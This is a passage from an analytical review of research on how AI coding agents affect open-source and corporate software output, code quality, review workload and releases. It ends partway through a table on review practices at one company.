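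Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) used traces like these to collect the 932,791 pull requests in *AIDev*, which come from 116,211 repositories. Most studies, including those on why projects reject agents' work, use a subset with fuller records, made up of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories starred by at least 100 users. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), Codex wrote 21,799 of these, or 65%, and Claude Code only 459. Codex came out on 16 May 2025 and the data end around 1 August, so an average over all the agents in AIDev mostly reflects Codex in its first eleven weeks.

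The labels that separate agent from human pull requests are also imperfect. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, checked 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents and found that people had written the substantive changes in 6% of them. In a sample of 200 pull requests labeled as human, an estimated 5.5% showed signs that AI had written the code or the description. Errors of this size would shrink a true difference of 10 percentage points between the two groups to about 9, and hidden use of AI could shrink it further.

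### Projects that adopted Cursor

The 806 projects in the Cursor study by He and colleagues adopted the tool between January 2024 and March 2025, and the data run to August 2025. Most of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors and 209 commits.

To find comparison projects, the researchers built a model that predicts how likely a project is to adopt Cursor in a given month. It uses the project's age, its activity in each of the previous six months and its earlier history. They then matched each adopter with three non-adopters that had similar predicted chances of adopting and used the same main programming language. For example, a growing TypeScript project is compared with other growing TypeScript projects rather than with one of the same size whose activity is declining. This produced 1,380 comparison projects.

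Adopters sped up sharply but briefly. In the first month, they made 55% more commits than expected from the comparison projects and added three to five times as many lines. In the second month, commits were 14.5% higher, and after that neither measure was significantly higher. Static-analysis warnings and cognitive complexity also rose, and stayed higher throughout the six months tracked after adoption. On average, warnings were 30% higher (95% interval 18% to 44%) and complexity was 42% higher (27% to 57%).

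The more likely of two explanations for the short speedup, according to He and colleagues, is that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. In months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration files, which suggests that they were using the tool, the speedup persisted. The other explanation is that messier code slowed developers down. He and colleagues found some evidence for this, since projects added fewer lines after their complexity rose. But they estimate that complexity would have to increase at least threefold to cancel the gain from Cursor, far more than the rise they measured.

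### Projects that merged agents' pull requests

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* shares three authors with the Cursor study and uses a similar method. It follows projects from January 2024 to November 2025. Most projects that adopted agents received their first pull request from one between April and July 2025. The study separates 401 projects with no visible earlier AI tool from 117 that already used an AI code editor such as Cursor.

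| Average change after adoption | Cursor adopters | Agent was first AI tool | Already used an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +3% (not significant) | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +29% | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (not significant) | +8% (not significant) | −1% (not significant) |

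The difference in speed between the two groups of agent adopters is too large to be due to chance. In the projects that already used AI editors, the editors may have provided most of the available gain before agents arrived. But those projects were also larger and more popular, so stricter review may have limited what the agents added. Complexity rose by similar amounts in both groups, so some projects got more complex code without a lasting increase in output.

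The speedup lasted longer in this study than in the Cursor study, at least in projects where the agent was the first AI tool. Project selection may partly explain the difference. This study included only projects with at least ten pull requests from agents, which excludes any that tried an agent once and gave up, while a project could enter the Cursor study by committing a single configuration file.

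The matching is also weaker than it looks. The monthly models had a 92–99% chance of ranking a random adopter above a random non-adopter, compared with 83–91% in the Cursor study. Such high figures mean that few non-adopters closely resemble the adopters, although He and colleagues treat them as a strength. The 117 projects with earlier AI editors share only 73 comparison projects. The complexity of those 117 projects was already significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent's pull request, so something other than the agent probably caused part of the 43% rise.

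### More code or worse code

Warnings and cognitive complexity are totals for a whole program, so both rise as it grows, even if the new code is no worse than the old. He and colleagues used a second model to check whether growth explains the rises they found. It predicts a project's warnings or complexity from the previous month's value, the project's current size and whether it uses Cursor. In this model, 1% more code goes with about 0.85% more warnings, and Cursor makes no detectable difference beyond that. Complexity is still about 9% higher with Cursor. Size could therefore explain the extra warnings, but not all of the extra complexity.

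The 9% isn't directly comparable with the original 42%. The second model controls for the previous month's complexity, so it estimates what Cursor adds in one month, and the increases over several months could add up to more than 9%. It is also puzzling that warnings still rose by 30% in the main model, since the paper lists lines of code as a control there too. If that control had fully removed the effect of size, the two models should roughly agree.

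Under the second model, size alone would explain a 30% rise in warnings only if adopters' programs were about 37% larger than they would otherwise have been. The paper doesn't report how much the programs grew. It reports a 29% rise in lines added per month, which changes total size much less. For example, if a program of 50,000 lines normally gains 2,000 lines a month, gaining 2,580 instead would leave it only 5–6% larger after half a year than it would otherwise have been. Young projects can grow much faster, especially in a burst like the one in the first month.

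*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* has no second model of this kind, so it's unclear how much of its 18% and 39% comes from size. Whether to adjust for size depends on the question. A maintainer has to deal with every warning, whatever the size of the program. But if the extra code provides features that people use, a higher total partly reflects a bigger program and doesn't show that agents write worse code.

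### Dependencies between modules

Neither of these studies measures architecture, and a program can have simple routines but tangled dependencies between its parts, or the reverse. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) measured those dependencies directly in 151 open-source Java projects. In 74 of them, configuration files or commit credits showed that developers had adopted an agentic tool, most often Claude Code. They compared the six months before and after adoption in these projects with the same period in the other 77, which were similar projects.

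They used a tool called Arcan, which maps how the parts of a program depend on each other and looks for four structural faults, known as architectural smells:

- Cyclic dependency: parts depend on each other in a circle. If the invoice code calls the customer code and the customer code calls the invoice code, neither can easily change alone.
- Unstable dependency: a part relies on another that is more likely to change than it is.
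- Hub-like dependency: many parts depend on one component, which itself depends on many others.
- God component: a single part has taken on too many jobs.

After adoption, the programs were 12.8% larger than expected from the comparison projects, but the number of code smells was only 1.1% higher, with a 95% interval from −8% to +11%. Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%. Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading this as an improvement, because about the same number of smells was spread over more code.

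The result is mildly reassuring about drift over six months, although it doesn't rule out a rise in smells of up to 11%. The researchers also had to drop some of the largest projects because Arcan ran out of memory on them. The great majority of the smells were cyclic dependencies, so the total is a poor guide to the other three kinds. Unstable dependencies rose by 5.8%, but the rise was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing four kinds at once.

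Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complicated code inside modules while respecting the boundaries between them. That would reconcile their result with the Cursor study, but nobody has tested this explanation on the same projects, and the Cursor adopters mostly used TypeScript, Python and JavaScript. Arcan also has no information about what the designers intended. It would miss the second date routine, which creates no circle or hub.

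### Reverts and follow-up commits

Other researchers follow individual changes after they merge. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Obada Kraishan compared 33,596 pull requests from the five agents in AIDev with 4,027 from people, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025. Kraishan then checked whether the merged ones were reverted within 90 days.

| Author of the pull request | Reverted within 90 days | Difference from human rate |
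|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | Significantly lower |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | Not significant |
| Cursor | 11.4% | Not significant |
| People | 11.5% | – |
| Copilot | 12.5% | Not significant |
| Devin | 14.5% | Significantly higher |

Averaging the five agents would hide the contrast between Codex and Devin. But the table may reflect differences between projects as much as differences between agents. The human pull requests come from 810 repositories, and about 70% of the agents' pull requests come from other repositories. If developers mostly used Codex in projects that rarely revert anything, Codex would look good even if its code were poor.

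The measure is also crude, because Kraishan looked only at the file that each pull request changed most and counted commits whose messages suggested a revert. Some of those commits may have reverted someone else's change to the same file. Such comparisons are easier inside one company, and a study of one by He and colleagues found that revert rates stayed flat as AI use grew.

Kraishan's measure of churn can depend heavily on the length of pull requests, because it divides the number of follow-up commits to the most-changed file by the number of lines in the pull request. The median was 0.5 commits per 100 lines for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, which makes Claude Code look about ten times better. But the median pull request was 495 lines for Claude Code and 52 for people. Multiplying the medians gives nearly the same number of follow-up commits for a typical pull request, roughly 2.5 for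 Claude Code and 2.8 for people.

### Bug fixes to agents' code

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, studied why people and agents later changed merged code in 182 projects that had used agents steadily. They tracked every line merged between May 2025 and May 2026 until a later commit changed or deleted it. They then classified that commit by purpose, such as bug fix, new feature or refactoring, using rules for clear cases and a language model for unclear ones.

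The results are hazard ratios, which compare how fast untouched lines in two groups get changed. If 100 of every 10,000 untouched human lines change in a month, a hazard ratio of 1.5 means about 150 of every 10,000 untouched agent lines do. For changes of any kind, the ratio was 1.11 (95% interval 0.85 to 1.45), so the study found no clear difference. For corrective changes, meaning bug fixes, security fixes and reverts, it was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12).

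The gap is modest in absolute terms. After 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed about 40 of every 1,000 lines written by agents and 27 of every 1,000 written by humans. Not all of these lines were faulty, since a bug fix often changes correct lines around the mistake.

Xia and Miller also ran security checkers on each commit. Agents' code had 14% more possible weaknesses per line than human code, and the number of serious ones per line was 51% higher. Kraishan found the opposite in AIDev, where 2.9% of agents' pull requests contained a suspicious pattern, compared with 4.6% of people's. However, Kraishan searched for only eight kinds of weakness, and most of the agents' pull requests came from Codex in 2025. Xia and Miller's results are probably the better guide to recent practice, because their data are newer and their statistical models allow for differences between projects.

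### Why the survival studies disagree

Three studies of how long agents' code lasts reached different conclusions. Xia and Miller found no clear difference between agents' code and human code. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that people changed lines from Copilot and Codex later than human lines in the same project, but found no difference for Devin's lines. Popescu and colleagues checked commits after three days, one week and three weeks, and found that human commits still had all their lines unchanged more often than commits from any of the five agents they studied.

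Rahman and colleagues tested whether differences in method cause the disagreement. They followed the code from 2,802 merged pull requests in AIDev until December 2025 and analysed it in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to track a line and whether to compare code only within the same project.

Whether Devin's code seems to last longer than human code depends on how the lines are weighted, because one pull request contains 42% of Devin's lines and developers later changed few of them. Counting every line equally gives a hazard ratio of 0.90, which suggests that Devin's code lasts longer, while counting every pull request equally gives 1.19, which suggests the opposite. Neither estimate is significant once the researchers allow for lines in one project changing together, as when a team deletes a whole folder. Many analyses ignore this and treat each line as independent. With that assumption,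 Devin's code changed significantly sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects, but in only 3 after the correction.

The researchers also tried other teams' methods on their own data:

| Study | Original result | Same method on Rahman and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | Agent lines get corrective changes at a 49% higher rate | 37% higher if language models classify the commits, 32% lower if keyword rules do; neither significant |
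| Popescu and colleagues | Human lines last longer than every agent's | Human lines last longer than those of Cursor, Claude Code and Devin, but not Codex's or Copilot's |
| *Not All Agents Are Equal* | Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code have less churn than people | No agent differs when compared within projects |

The first row is weaker evidence against Xia and Miller's result than it appears, because Rahman and colleagues' keyword rules often disagreed with human judgement. Labels from the language models matched human labels about as well as two people's labels matched each other. The models' labels gave 37%, close to the original 49%. Xia and Miller also checked 100 of their own labels by hand and found few errors. Their result is plausible but still needs confirmation on other projects.

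In most of the analyses, code from Copilot's agent lasted longer than human code. Within the same projects, developers changed the agent's lines at about two thirds the rate of human-written lines (95% interval 46% to 95%). A line may survive because it is correct, because nobody uses it, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it, so lasting longer isn't necessarily a sign of quality.

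### Who does the repairs

Rahman and colleagues found that people still did most of the maintenance on agents' code in 2025, making 88% of the later commits that changed it. When an agent changed such code, it was nearly always the agent that had written it. Devin typically changed its own code within three days, often to continue the same task.

Agents may be taking on more of this work. In Xia and Miller's data, which run to May 2026, agents made nearly half of the changes to lines that agents had written. Agents made at most 10% of the line changes in Rahman and colleagues' data, so counting lines instead of commits doesn't explain the difference. But Xia and Miller chose projects that used agents steadily, so their figure would probably be higher even if agents' share of the work had not grown.

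*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examined which pull requests from coding agents need a fix soon after merging. Time spent in review did little to predict this. The number of commits before the merge was a better predictor. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. A change that took many attempts may still have faults when it merges.

Repair work matters more when the people doing it have little time to spare. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu and Poonacha K., 2025) studied open-source projects after GitHub Copilot arrived. Output rose, mostly because less experienced contributors wrote more, but their code needed more rework to meet the projects' standards. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own.

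Extra reviewing alone probably doesn't explain that drop. If a core developer had split their time equally between reviewing and coding, 6.5% more reviewing would account for only about a third of it. Each review may also have taken longer, or developers may have fixed the code themselves. The study covers Copilot, not autonomous agents, which can send reviewers far more code.

No comparable study of agents separates experienced developers from the rest. In the nearest evidence, Xia and Miller found that when agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a human commit the next month was corrective were about 9% higher. If 20% of human commits were corrective at the lower share, about 21.4% would be at the higher one. The difference is small, and the projects with more agent code may have differed in other ways.

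### Whether good projects fare better

These averages hide large differences between projects. In one project in Rahman and colleagues' data, later commits changed 17% of the agent-written lines and 93% of the human-written ones, while in another they changed 73% of the agent-written lines and 1% of the human-written ones. This variation would fit the amplifier claim if the projects where agents do badly were already badly run.

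Xia and Miller came close to testing this. For each of 177 projects, they calculated how fast agents' lines changed relative to human lines, then checked which project features predicted the ratio. Comparing against human code in the same project keeps a messy project from looking worse merely because its developers rewrite everything often. A predictor of this ratio is therefore similar to b2 in the equation for the amplifier claim.

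Projects with more technical debt at the start had higher ratios, consistent with the claim, but the result was not significant. The share of pull requests merged without review was the only significant predictor. For each additional 10 percentage points, agents' lines changed about 6% faster relative to human ones. Ratios were also higher in projects that changed their tests more often, the opposite of what the researchers expected, though this too could be chance.

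This only weakly supports the amplifier claim. The interval for unreviewed merges barely excludes no effect, and the researchers picked their six predictors after exploring the data, which makes a chance finding more likely. Together, the six predictors explained only 6% of the variation between projects. The ratio also includes every later change, even new features, so a high value may not mean the agents' code was bad. A more direct test would apply the same method to bug fixes alone and measure each project's quality before it started using agents.

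## From code written to software released

Merged code may wait weeks for a release, and some of it never reaches users. Two large studies from 2026 follow work beyond the merge. Demirer and colleagues track GitHub developers through to their releases, and Chen and Stratton track firms through to their finished tasks. Both find that finished work grows much less than code, but the size of the gap depends on the comparison group in one study and on the version of the paper in the other.

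### Matching developers with the year before

Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records up to March 2026 with Microsoft's internal data on who used GitHub Copilot. By 2025, many developers were using AI without leaving a public trace, and those who weren't using it may have been less active for other reasons. So the researchers took their comparison developers from a year earlier.

Suppose a developer first used Codex on 3 June 2025 and had made 20 commits in the previous 11 weeks. The match is someone who opened a pull request on 3 June 2024, had made about 20 commits in the 11 weeks before that, and never visibly adopted any of the tools in the study. The match must have opened a pull request that day because people often try new tools during busy periods, and the extra work of a busy month would otherwise look like an effect of the tool.

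Before adoption, the two groups moved in parallel. By weeks 21–30 after adoption, commits were 36% higher for users of autocomplete and 109% higher for users of agents that work beside the developer. Commits written by autonomous agents added another 34%. The paper adds these effects to get rounded totals of 40%, 140% and 180% for the three generations of tools. The same method gives increases of 50% in the number of projects a developer works on and 30% in releases. The researchers didn't follow one group of developers through all three generations. They also have no separate release estimate for autonomous agents, because they couldn't tell which releases depended on the agents' work.

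The autocomplete result is roughly in line with the gain of about 26% that earlier field experiments found. But the percentages are averages in which every developer counts equally. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, although their combined output rises by only 11%.

The combined output of all the adopters rose by much less than the headline figures suggest, because the most active developers had the smallest percentage gains. The busiest quarter of agent users made about 77% of all the commits before adoption, and their commits rose by 62%, compared with 217% in the least active quarter. A second calculation, which compares average output within each tenth of developers, puts the busiest tenth's gain in commits at only 12%. Developers in the top tenth for releases didn't release any more than before (−0.7%, with a standard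 error of 2.1 points). Activity is a poor measure of engineering quality, so the smaller gains among busier developers are weak evidence against the amplifier claim.

The release estimate also covers only about 12% of the agent users, because the method needs developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before adoption. It therefore leaves out anyone who released a first program thanks to an agent. Releases rose 29% among Claude Code adopters and 38% among adopters of Copilot's autonomous agent, but didn't detectably rise among adopters of Codex or of Copilot's in-editor agent. The tools attracted different people, so these differences don't show which tool is better.

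### What happens when developers adopt other tools

To check their method, Demirer and colleagues applied it to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription with extra features for collaboration, should have little effect on output. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run, and the researchers identified its adopters by a configuration file, much as they did for Claude Code. Because Docker may really help developers, they treat its result as an upper limit on the bias in their method.

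| Rise in weeks 21–30 | Autocomplete (2022) | GitHub Pro (2022) | Agents beside the developer (2025) | Docker (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 179% | 741% | 183% |
| Commits | 36% | 14% (not significant) | 109% | 23% |
| Pull requests | 11% | −23% (not significant) | 65% | 22% |
| Projects | 14% | 4% (not significant) | 26% | 4% |
| Releases | 10% | 8% (not significant) | 20% | 12% |

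Even if the whole Docker effect were bias and we subtracted it, agents would still have raised commits by about 86 percentage points. They would have raised releases by only 8 points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 18 if the agent and Docker estimates are independent. The study therefore provides good evidence that agents increase coding activity but much weaker evidence that they increase releases.

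Autocomplete's 228% rise in lines is close to the figures for GitHub Pro and Docker. The paper describes the effects of the non-AI tools as much smaller at every layer, but that is true only in comparison with agents. The effects of GitHub Pro and Docker also drop steeply between lines and releases, so some of the drop for AI tools probably comes from the method. One likely cause is that a developer who wrote very little before adoption can easily show a rise of several thousand percent in lines. This is another reason to distrust the elasticity of 0.25, which relies on the autocomplete figures.

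Some of Docker's 2025 adopters were probably using AI too, which would weaken the check by making Docker's results look more like an agent's than they should. GitHub Pro's 2022 adopters mostly avoid this problem, but there were only about 1,200 of them, so their results are imprecise.

Demirer and colleagues disclose that two of the three, Mert Demirer and Leon Musolff, were postdocs at Microsoft and are now paid consultants to it. Microsoft owns GitHub, sells Copilot and supplied some of the data, which outsiders can't check. The results don't obviously favour Microsoft, since Claude Code's adopters gained far more than Copilot's and the main conclusion is that little of the extra code reaches users.

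The data also cover only public projects. The researchers checked internal records for November 2025 and found that their method had identified 24% of the people using Copilot's autonomous agent. The rest used it only in private projects, where most companies keep their software.

### New apps and their users

Demirer and colleagues also counted new programs in four marketplaces, where they could see whether anyone used the results.

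| Marketplace | New programs per month before | New programs per month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 (April) |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025), after years of decline | About 60,000 (middle of the year) |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 (middle of the year) |

The fourth, an older desktop software site called SourceForge, showed no acceleration. In the Chrome Web Store, growth began in 2024, before agents were common, so agents can't explain all of it.

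Total use did not grow with the number of programs. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new programs received in their first three months. The totals were roughly flat for Apple and Google Play and kept falling for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. For Chrome extensions, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

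The paper concludes that the new apps brought consumers no large benefit, either as hits or as niche products that suit a few people better. Its evidence is good on hits but weaker on niche products, because the number of apps that find a small audience can rise even as their share of new apps falls. If Apple's store gained 50,000 apps a month and 21% reached ten ratings, that would be 10,500 apps. If it gained 100,000 and 14% reached ten ratings, that would be 14,000, an increase of 3,500 even though most of the extra apps found no audience.

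The totals also don't show why use stayed flat. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time for apps than before, in which case even good ones would mostly take users from each other. Demirer and colleagues say their data can't separate these explanations. The marketplace data also have no comparison group and exclude the software that companies write for themselves.

### Inside firms

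Chen and Stratton studied that missing part of the industry, using records from Jellyfish, a company whose software analyses the work of engineering teams. The records link GitHub activity to Jira, a program where firms list their tasks as "issues". An issue counts as resolved once the work is in use, so a resolved issue is closer to finished software than a merged pull request is. The records also cover epics, which are whole projects or features made up of many issues.

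The study uses a staggered difference-in-differences design, based on when each firm adopted agents. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depends largely on how long a firm's security checks, legal approval and small trials take, which should have little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

The paper has gone through several revisions. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms and 300 million recorded events, while the November version covers fewer firms (655) but more events (445 million). According to *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), an episode about the study from the German podcast Software Architektur im Stream, the later sample includes 720,542 developers. The November figures below come from Woodruff's summary.

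| After firms adopted agents | August version (data to March 2026) | November version (data to August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise; gains above 12% ruled out | +14% (borderline significance) |
| Review time | About +49% | +56% |

In August, commits also rose by 20%. The earlier AI assistants, including autocomplete and chat, had raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Neither kind of tool significantly raised the number of epics firms completed.

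The change in resolved issues is the most important difference between the versions. The November estimate, 13.7%, is higher than the largest plausible gain in the August version. Better models in the spring and summer of 2026 or firms learning to use agents could explain this, but the set of firms also changed. Press reports based on the August version, such as Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), now look too pessimistic.

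The share of the gain that reaches finished work may have changed less. In the November version, the rise in resolved issues is 38% as large as the rise in pull requests. The August results were consistent with any share up to about 52%. Among agent users in the GitHub study, the rise in releases is 31% as large as the rise in pull requests, before any correction for the Docker result. In both studies, then, roughly a third of the gain in pull requests reaches the final stage measured, although resolving an issue is quite different from releasing software.

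The firms' gains in code are much smaller than the GitHub developers', partly because Chen and Stratton measure adoption by firm, and many people at a firm may not use the new tool. If 40% of a firm's developers used an agent and each opened 60% more pull requests, the firm's total would rise by 24%. Some developers may also have used agents before their firm officially adopted them, which would make the measured effect too small.

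### Where the extra code waits

The August version found that reviewers requested changes on 13% of pull requests before agents arrived and on nearly twice that share afterwards. Suppose the new share is 25% and a firm that used to open 100 pull requests now opens 123. The number that pass without a change request rises from 87 to about 92, an increase of only 6%, and reviewers send back about 18 of the 23 extra pull requests.

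Lower quality is a more likely reason for this than larger pull requests, which could have given reviewers more to object to. The totals imply that the average pull request grew by only about 6% in either version, and Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, reports that size stayed flat in the August version. Reviewers may also have become stricter about code they knew an agent had written.

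According to Woodruff, the November version reports that pull requests waited 60% longer for a reviewer and that the review itself then took 59% longer. Reviewers also wrote 39% more comments per change. Woodruff concludes that firms responded to agents by reviewing changes more carefully.

The paper estimates that review labour rose by 43%, while the number of pull requests rose by 36%. If both figures describe the same firms and period, reviewers spent only about 6% more labour on each pull request. Most of the added review time would then be waiting, for example while the author revised the code or the reviewer did something else. The extra comments and change requests still suggest that reviewers found more to criticise.

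Firms can't quickly fix this by hiring. People who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews, and new employees need time to learn it. By November, 79% of the firms had adopted automated review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption, so reviewers may be catching most of the extra faults. But many faults are never reported, and as Woodruff points out, the study has no data on outages. Firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably better organised than most. If the amplifier claim is right, other firms would do worse than these averages suggest, but the averages don't separate well-run firms from badly run ones.

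An earlier account of the same research was more positive about review. When the first version came out in January 2026, with data on 500 companies, Jellyfish wrote that pull requests were moving through firms faster and that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. That version also found no significant rise in finished features. The review bottleneck may have appeared only as agents replaced the earlier assistants, or the later data may have made it easier to detect.

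### Pull requests at Microsoft

Studies that measure work only up to the pull request report more favourable results. In Microsoft's Cloud+AI organisation, 16,223 engineers completed an estimated 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks when they used GitHub Copilot most than in weeks when they didn't use it. The estimate is based on 43 weeks of data and compares each engineer with themselves, so differences in skill between heavy and light users can't explain it.

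An engineer may use Copilot more in a busy week because there is more to do. The analysis therefore also holds constant the time that engineers spent actively coding and using a web browser, so the 40.5% is a difference at equal coding and browsing time. Suppose an engineer normally completes three pull requests in 20 hours of coding, and with Copilot completes three in 15 hours. Output per hour of coding has risen by a third, but the team gets no more pull requests unless the engineer uses the five saved hours to produce them.

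The result also compares the two extremes of use, so it isn't the average gain from giving engineers the tool. And engineers may use Copilot most in weeks when their tasks suit it. The analysis tests for a shift towards easier kinds of task, but no such test can cover every difference between tasks.

Murphy-Hill (2026) examined Microsoft's introduction of two command-line agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI, in early 2026. Among tens of thousands of engineers, those who adopted the agents merged roughly 24% more pull requests, close to the 23% in the August version of the Harvard study. These results are consistent with weak pass-through, because both Microsoft analyses stop before the stage where most of the gain seems to disappear.

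### Other explanations for the gap

A bottleneck in review is the explanation that best fits the evidence from firms, but several others could account for part of the gap.

The extra code may not have shipped yet. Quartz (2026) notes that code can take weeks or months to ship and that autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025. In the GitHub study, releases did rise gradually after adoption. But a fixed delay only postpones a gain. If a firm starts 130 tasks a month instead of 100 and each takes two months, it will finish 130 a month from the third month on. The GitHub estimates cover the fifth to seventh months after adoption, so delay could explain the whole gap only if software took longer than that to ship, or if unfinished work kept piling up. The larger gain in resolved issues in the November data could reflect a long delay, but it could equally reflect better models.

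Agents may also lead firms to take on larger tasks, in which case a count of tasks would understate the gain. To check this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average. A large shift in the planned size of tasks is therefore unlikely. However, the predictions may miss extra work that nobody mentioned in the issue, such as more thorough tests or a clean-up of nearby code. Jellyfish suggests that firms may be spending some of the time they save on such work. This could make later changes easier without raising the number of features today.

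Some of the delay in review may come from new rules. Woodruff mentions an engineer, one of 21 whom Chen and Stratton interviewed, whose company began requiring a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. A rule like this lengthens the queue even if the code is no worse than before. Such rules would explain longer waits better than they would explain the rise in comments, and nobody has measured how many firms have them. This company introduced its rule in response to the agents' mistakes, so the added delay is arguably part of the effect of adopting agents.

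Weak demand is a poor explanation inside firms. A firm with nothing more to build would have little reason to produce 44% more code and let it wait for review. It could instead produce the same software with fewer people, but the August version found no significant change in employment. It ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff. For engineers, it ruled out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a real gain in output per engineer is still possible. If a firm resolved the same number of issues with 12% fewer engineers, each remaining engineer would be resolving about 14% more. Weak demand is much more plausible in the app stores, where the extra programs reached the market but few people used them.

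The measures of output may also be at fault. In describing how it assesses its own engineers, Microsoft warns that counts of code and pull requests measure activity rather than the value delivered. These counts become even less reliable when a company makes them a target, as a company studied by He and colleagues did. Counts of finished work, such as releases, can also miss increases in output. A team that releases every two weeks will have 26 releases a year however much each one contains, so its agents could double the number of new features without changing the count.

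Counting resolved issues avoids that problem but misses work that nobody records. With an agent, a developer may fix a small fault in less time than it takes to describe it in Jira. If developers now make one such unrecorded fix for every ten issues they resolve, and made none before, including those fixes would raise the 14% gain in the November version to about 25%, still well below the 36% rise in pull requests.

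## Human reviewers in one company, and automated review

In most of the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, people still reviewed the extra code, and reviews took longer. One company instead used software for much of its reviewing. A study by He and colleagues draws on that company's records, which cover human review in more detail than any study of many firms. Other researchers have measured what automated reviewers catch, which helps show what the company may have gained and lost.

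### A target of twice as many pull requests

The company has several hundred engineers and sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company let its developers use AI tools without limit. They started with Cursor and later mostly used Claude Code. The newest model released during the study was Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

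*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. On the company's own measure the increase was 2.31-fold, so the company met its target in the tenth month. By then it was spending $856 per developer per month on Claude Code, or about $19 per pull request.

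AI didn't necessarily cause all of this increase, because other things at the company changed too. The researchers therefore used a staggered difference-in-differences design on individual developers, taking adoption dates from the tools' logs. The size of the effect depends on the method:

| Method | Gain in pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| Gain at the level of AI use reached in April 2026 | 72% |
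| The same, allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month | 46% |
| Average gain over all months after adoption | 42% |
| The same, allowing for monthly changes | 22% |
| Average gain compared only with developers who had not yet adopted AI (two methods) | 14% (borderline significance) and 18% (not significant) |

The researchers prefer the 46% estimate, which describes developers who have used AI for some time. The last three rows also include developers' first months of use, when the gain was smaller, so the last row is best compared with the 22%. Only the last row rules out forbidden comparisons, which use earlier adopters as the comparison group for later ones.

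He and colleagues think the methods in the last row understate the gain. Output rose steeply across the company in early 2026, even among developers counted as not yet using AI, and these methods subtract that rise. But some of those developers were probably using AI. Of the 113 who never appeared in the tools' logs, 36 had opened pull requests that the company labelled as AI-made.

The 46% combines a 12% jump when a developer starts using AI with a further gain that grows with the number of AI-written lines the developer has accumulated. He and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from continued use. However, their formula uses the logarithm of accumulated lines, so each doubling adds only 1.7%. The first 1,000 lines, which probably took most developers no more than a few weeks, account for nearly two thirds of the further gain. A separate estimate without this formula puts the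 total gain at 51% after three months, 55% after six and 99% after nine. The models also improved during those months, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of continued use.

### Whether the extra pull requests were real work

A developer whose company counts pull requests could meet the target by splitting every change in two. He and colleagues made four checks for this and for other ways of raising the count without a real gain in productivity:

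- Output barely changed when the company announced the target. Each developer's output rose only once they started using AI, whereas gaming would probably have begun at the announcement, among users and non-users alike.
- The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Splitting would normally make pull requests smaller.
- Developers opened 2.1 times as many pull requests for new features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times for all kinds. The increase therefore didn't come mainly from routine work, such as updating the outside code that a program relies on.
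- Developers were active on about one more day per month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

The size check does not rule out splitting, because agents often write more lines for the same task. If a change that takes 35 lines by hand takes an agent 120, a developer could split it into two pull requests of 60 lines, and both the number of pull requests and their median size would rise. But the number of files per pull request stayed the same, and splitting would probably have reduced it.

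The check on the type of work relies on pull request titles, which AI tools write in a more uniform style than people do. Pull requests that the researchers couldn't classify grew only 1.2-fold, so some of the apparent growth in features and fixes may come from better labelling. The checks indicate that deliberate gaming is unlikely, but they can't show whether the extra work was useful, because the researchers had no records of releases or resolved issues.

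### Silent approvals

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of developers who reviewed them grew only 1.5-fold. The table shows how the company coped. Its last two columns assume 100 pull requests before and 310 afterwards.

| Kind of review | Share before | Share by April 2026 | Number before | Number by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
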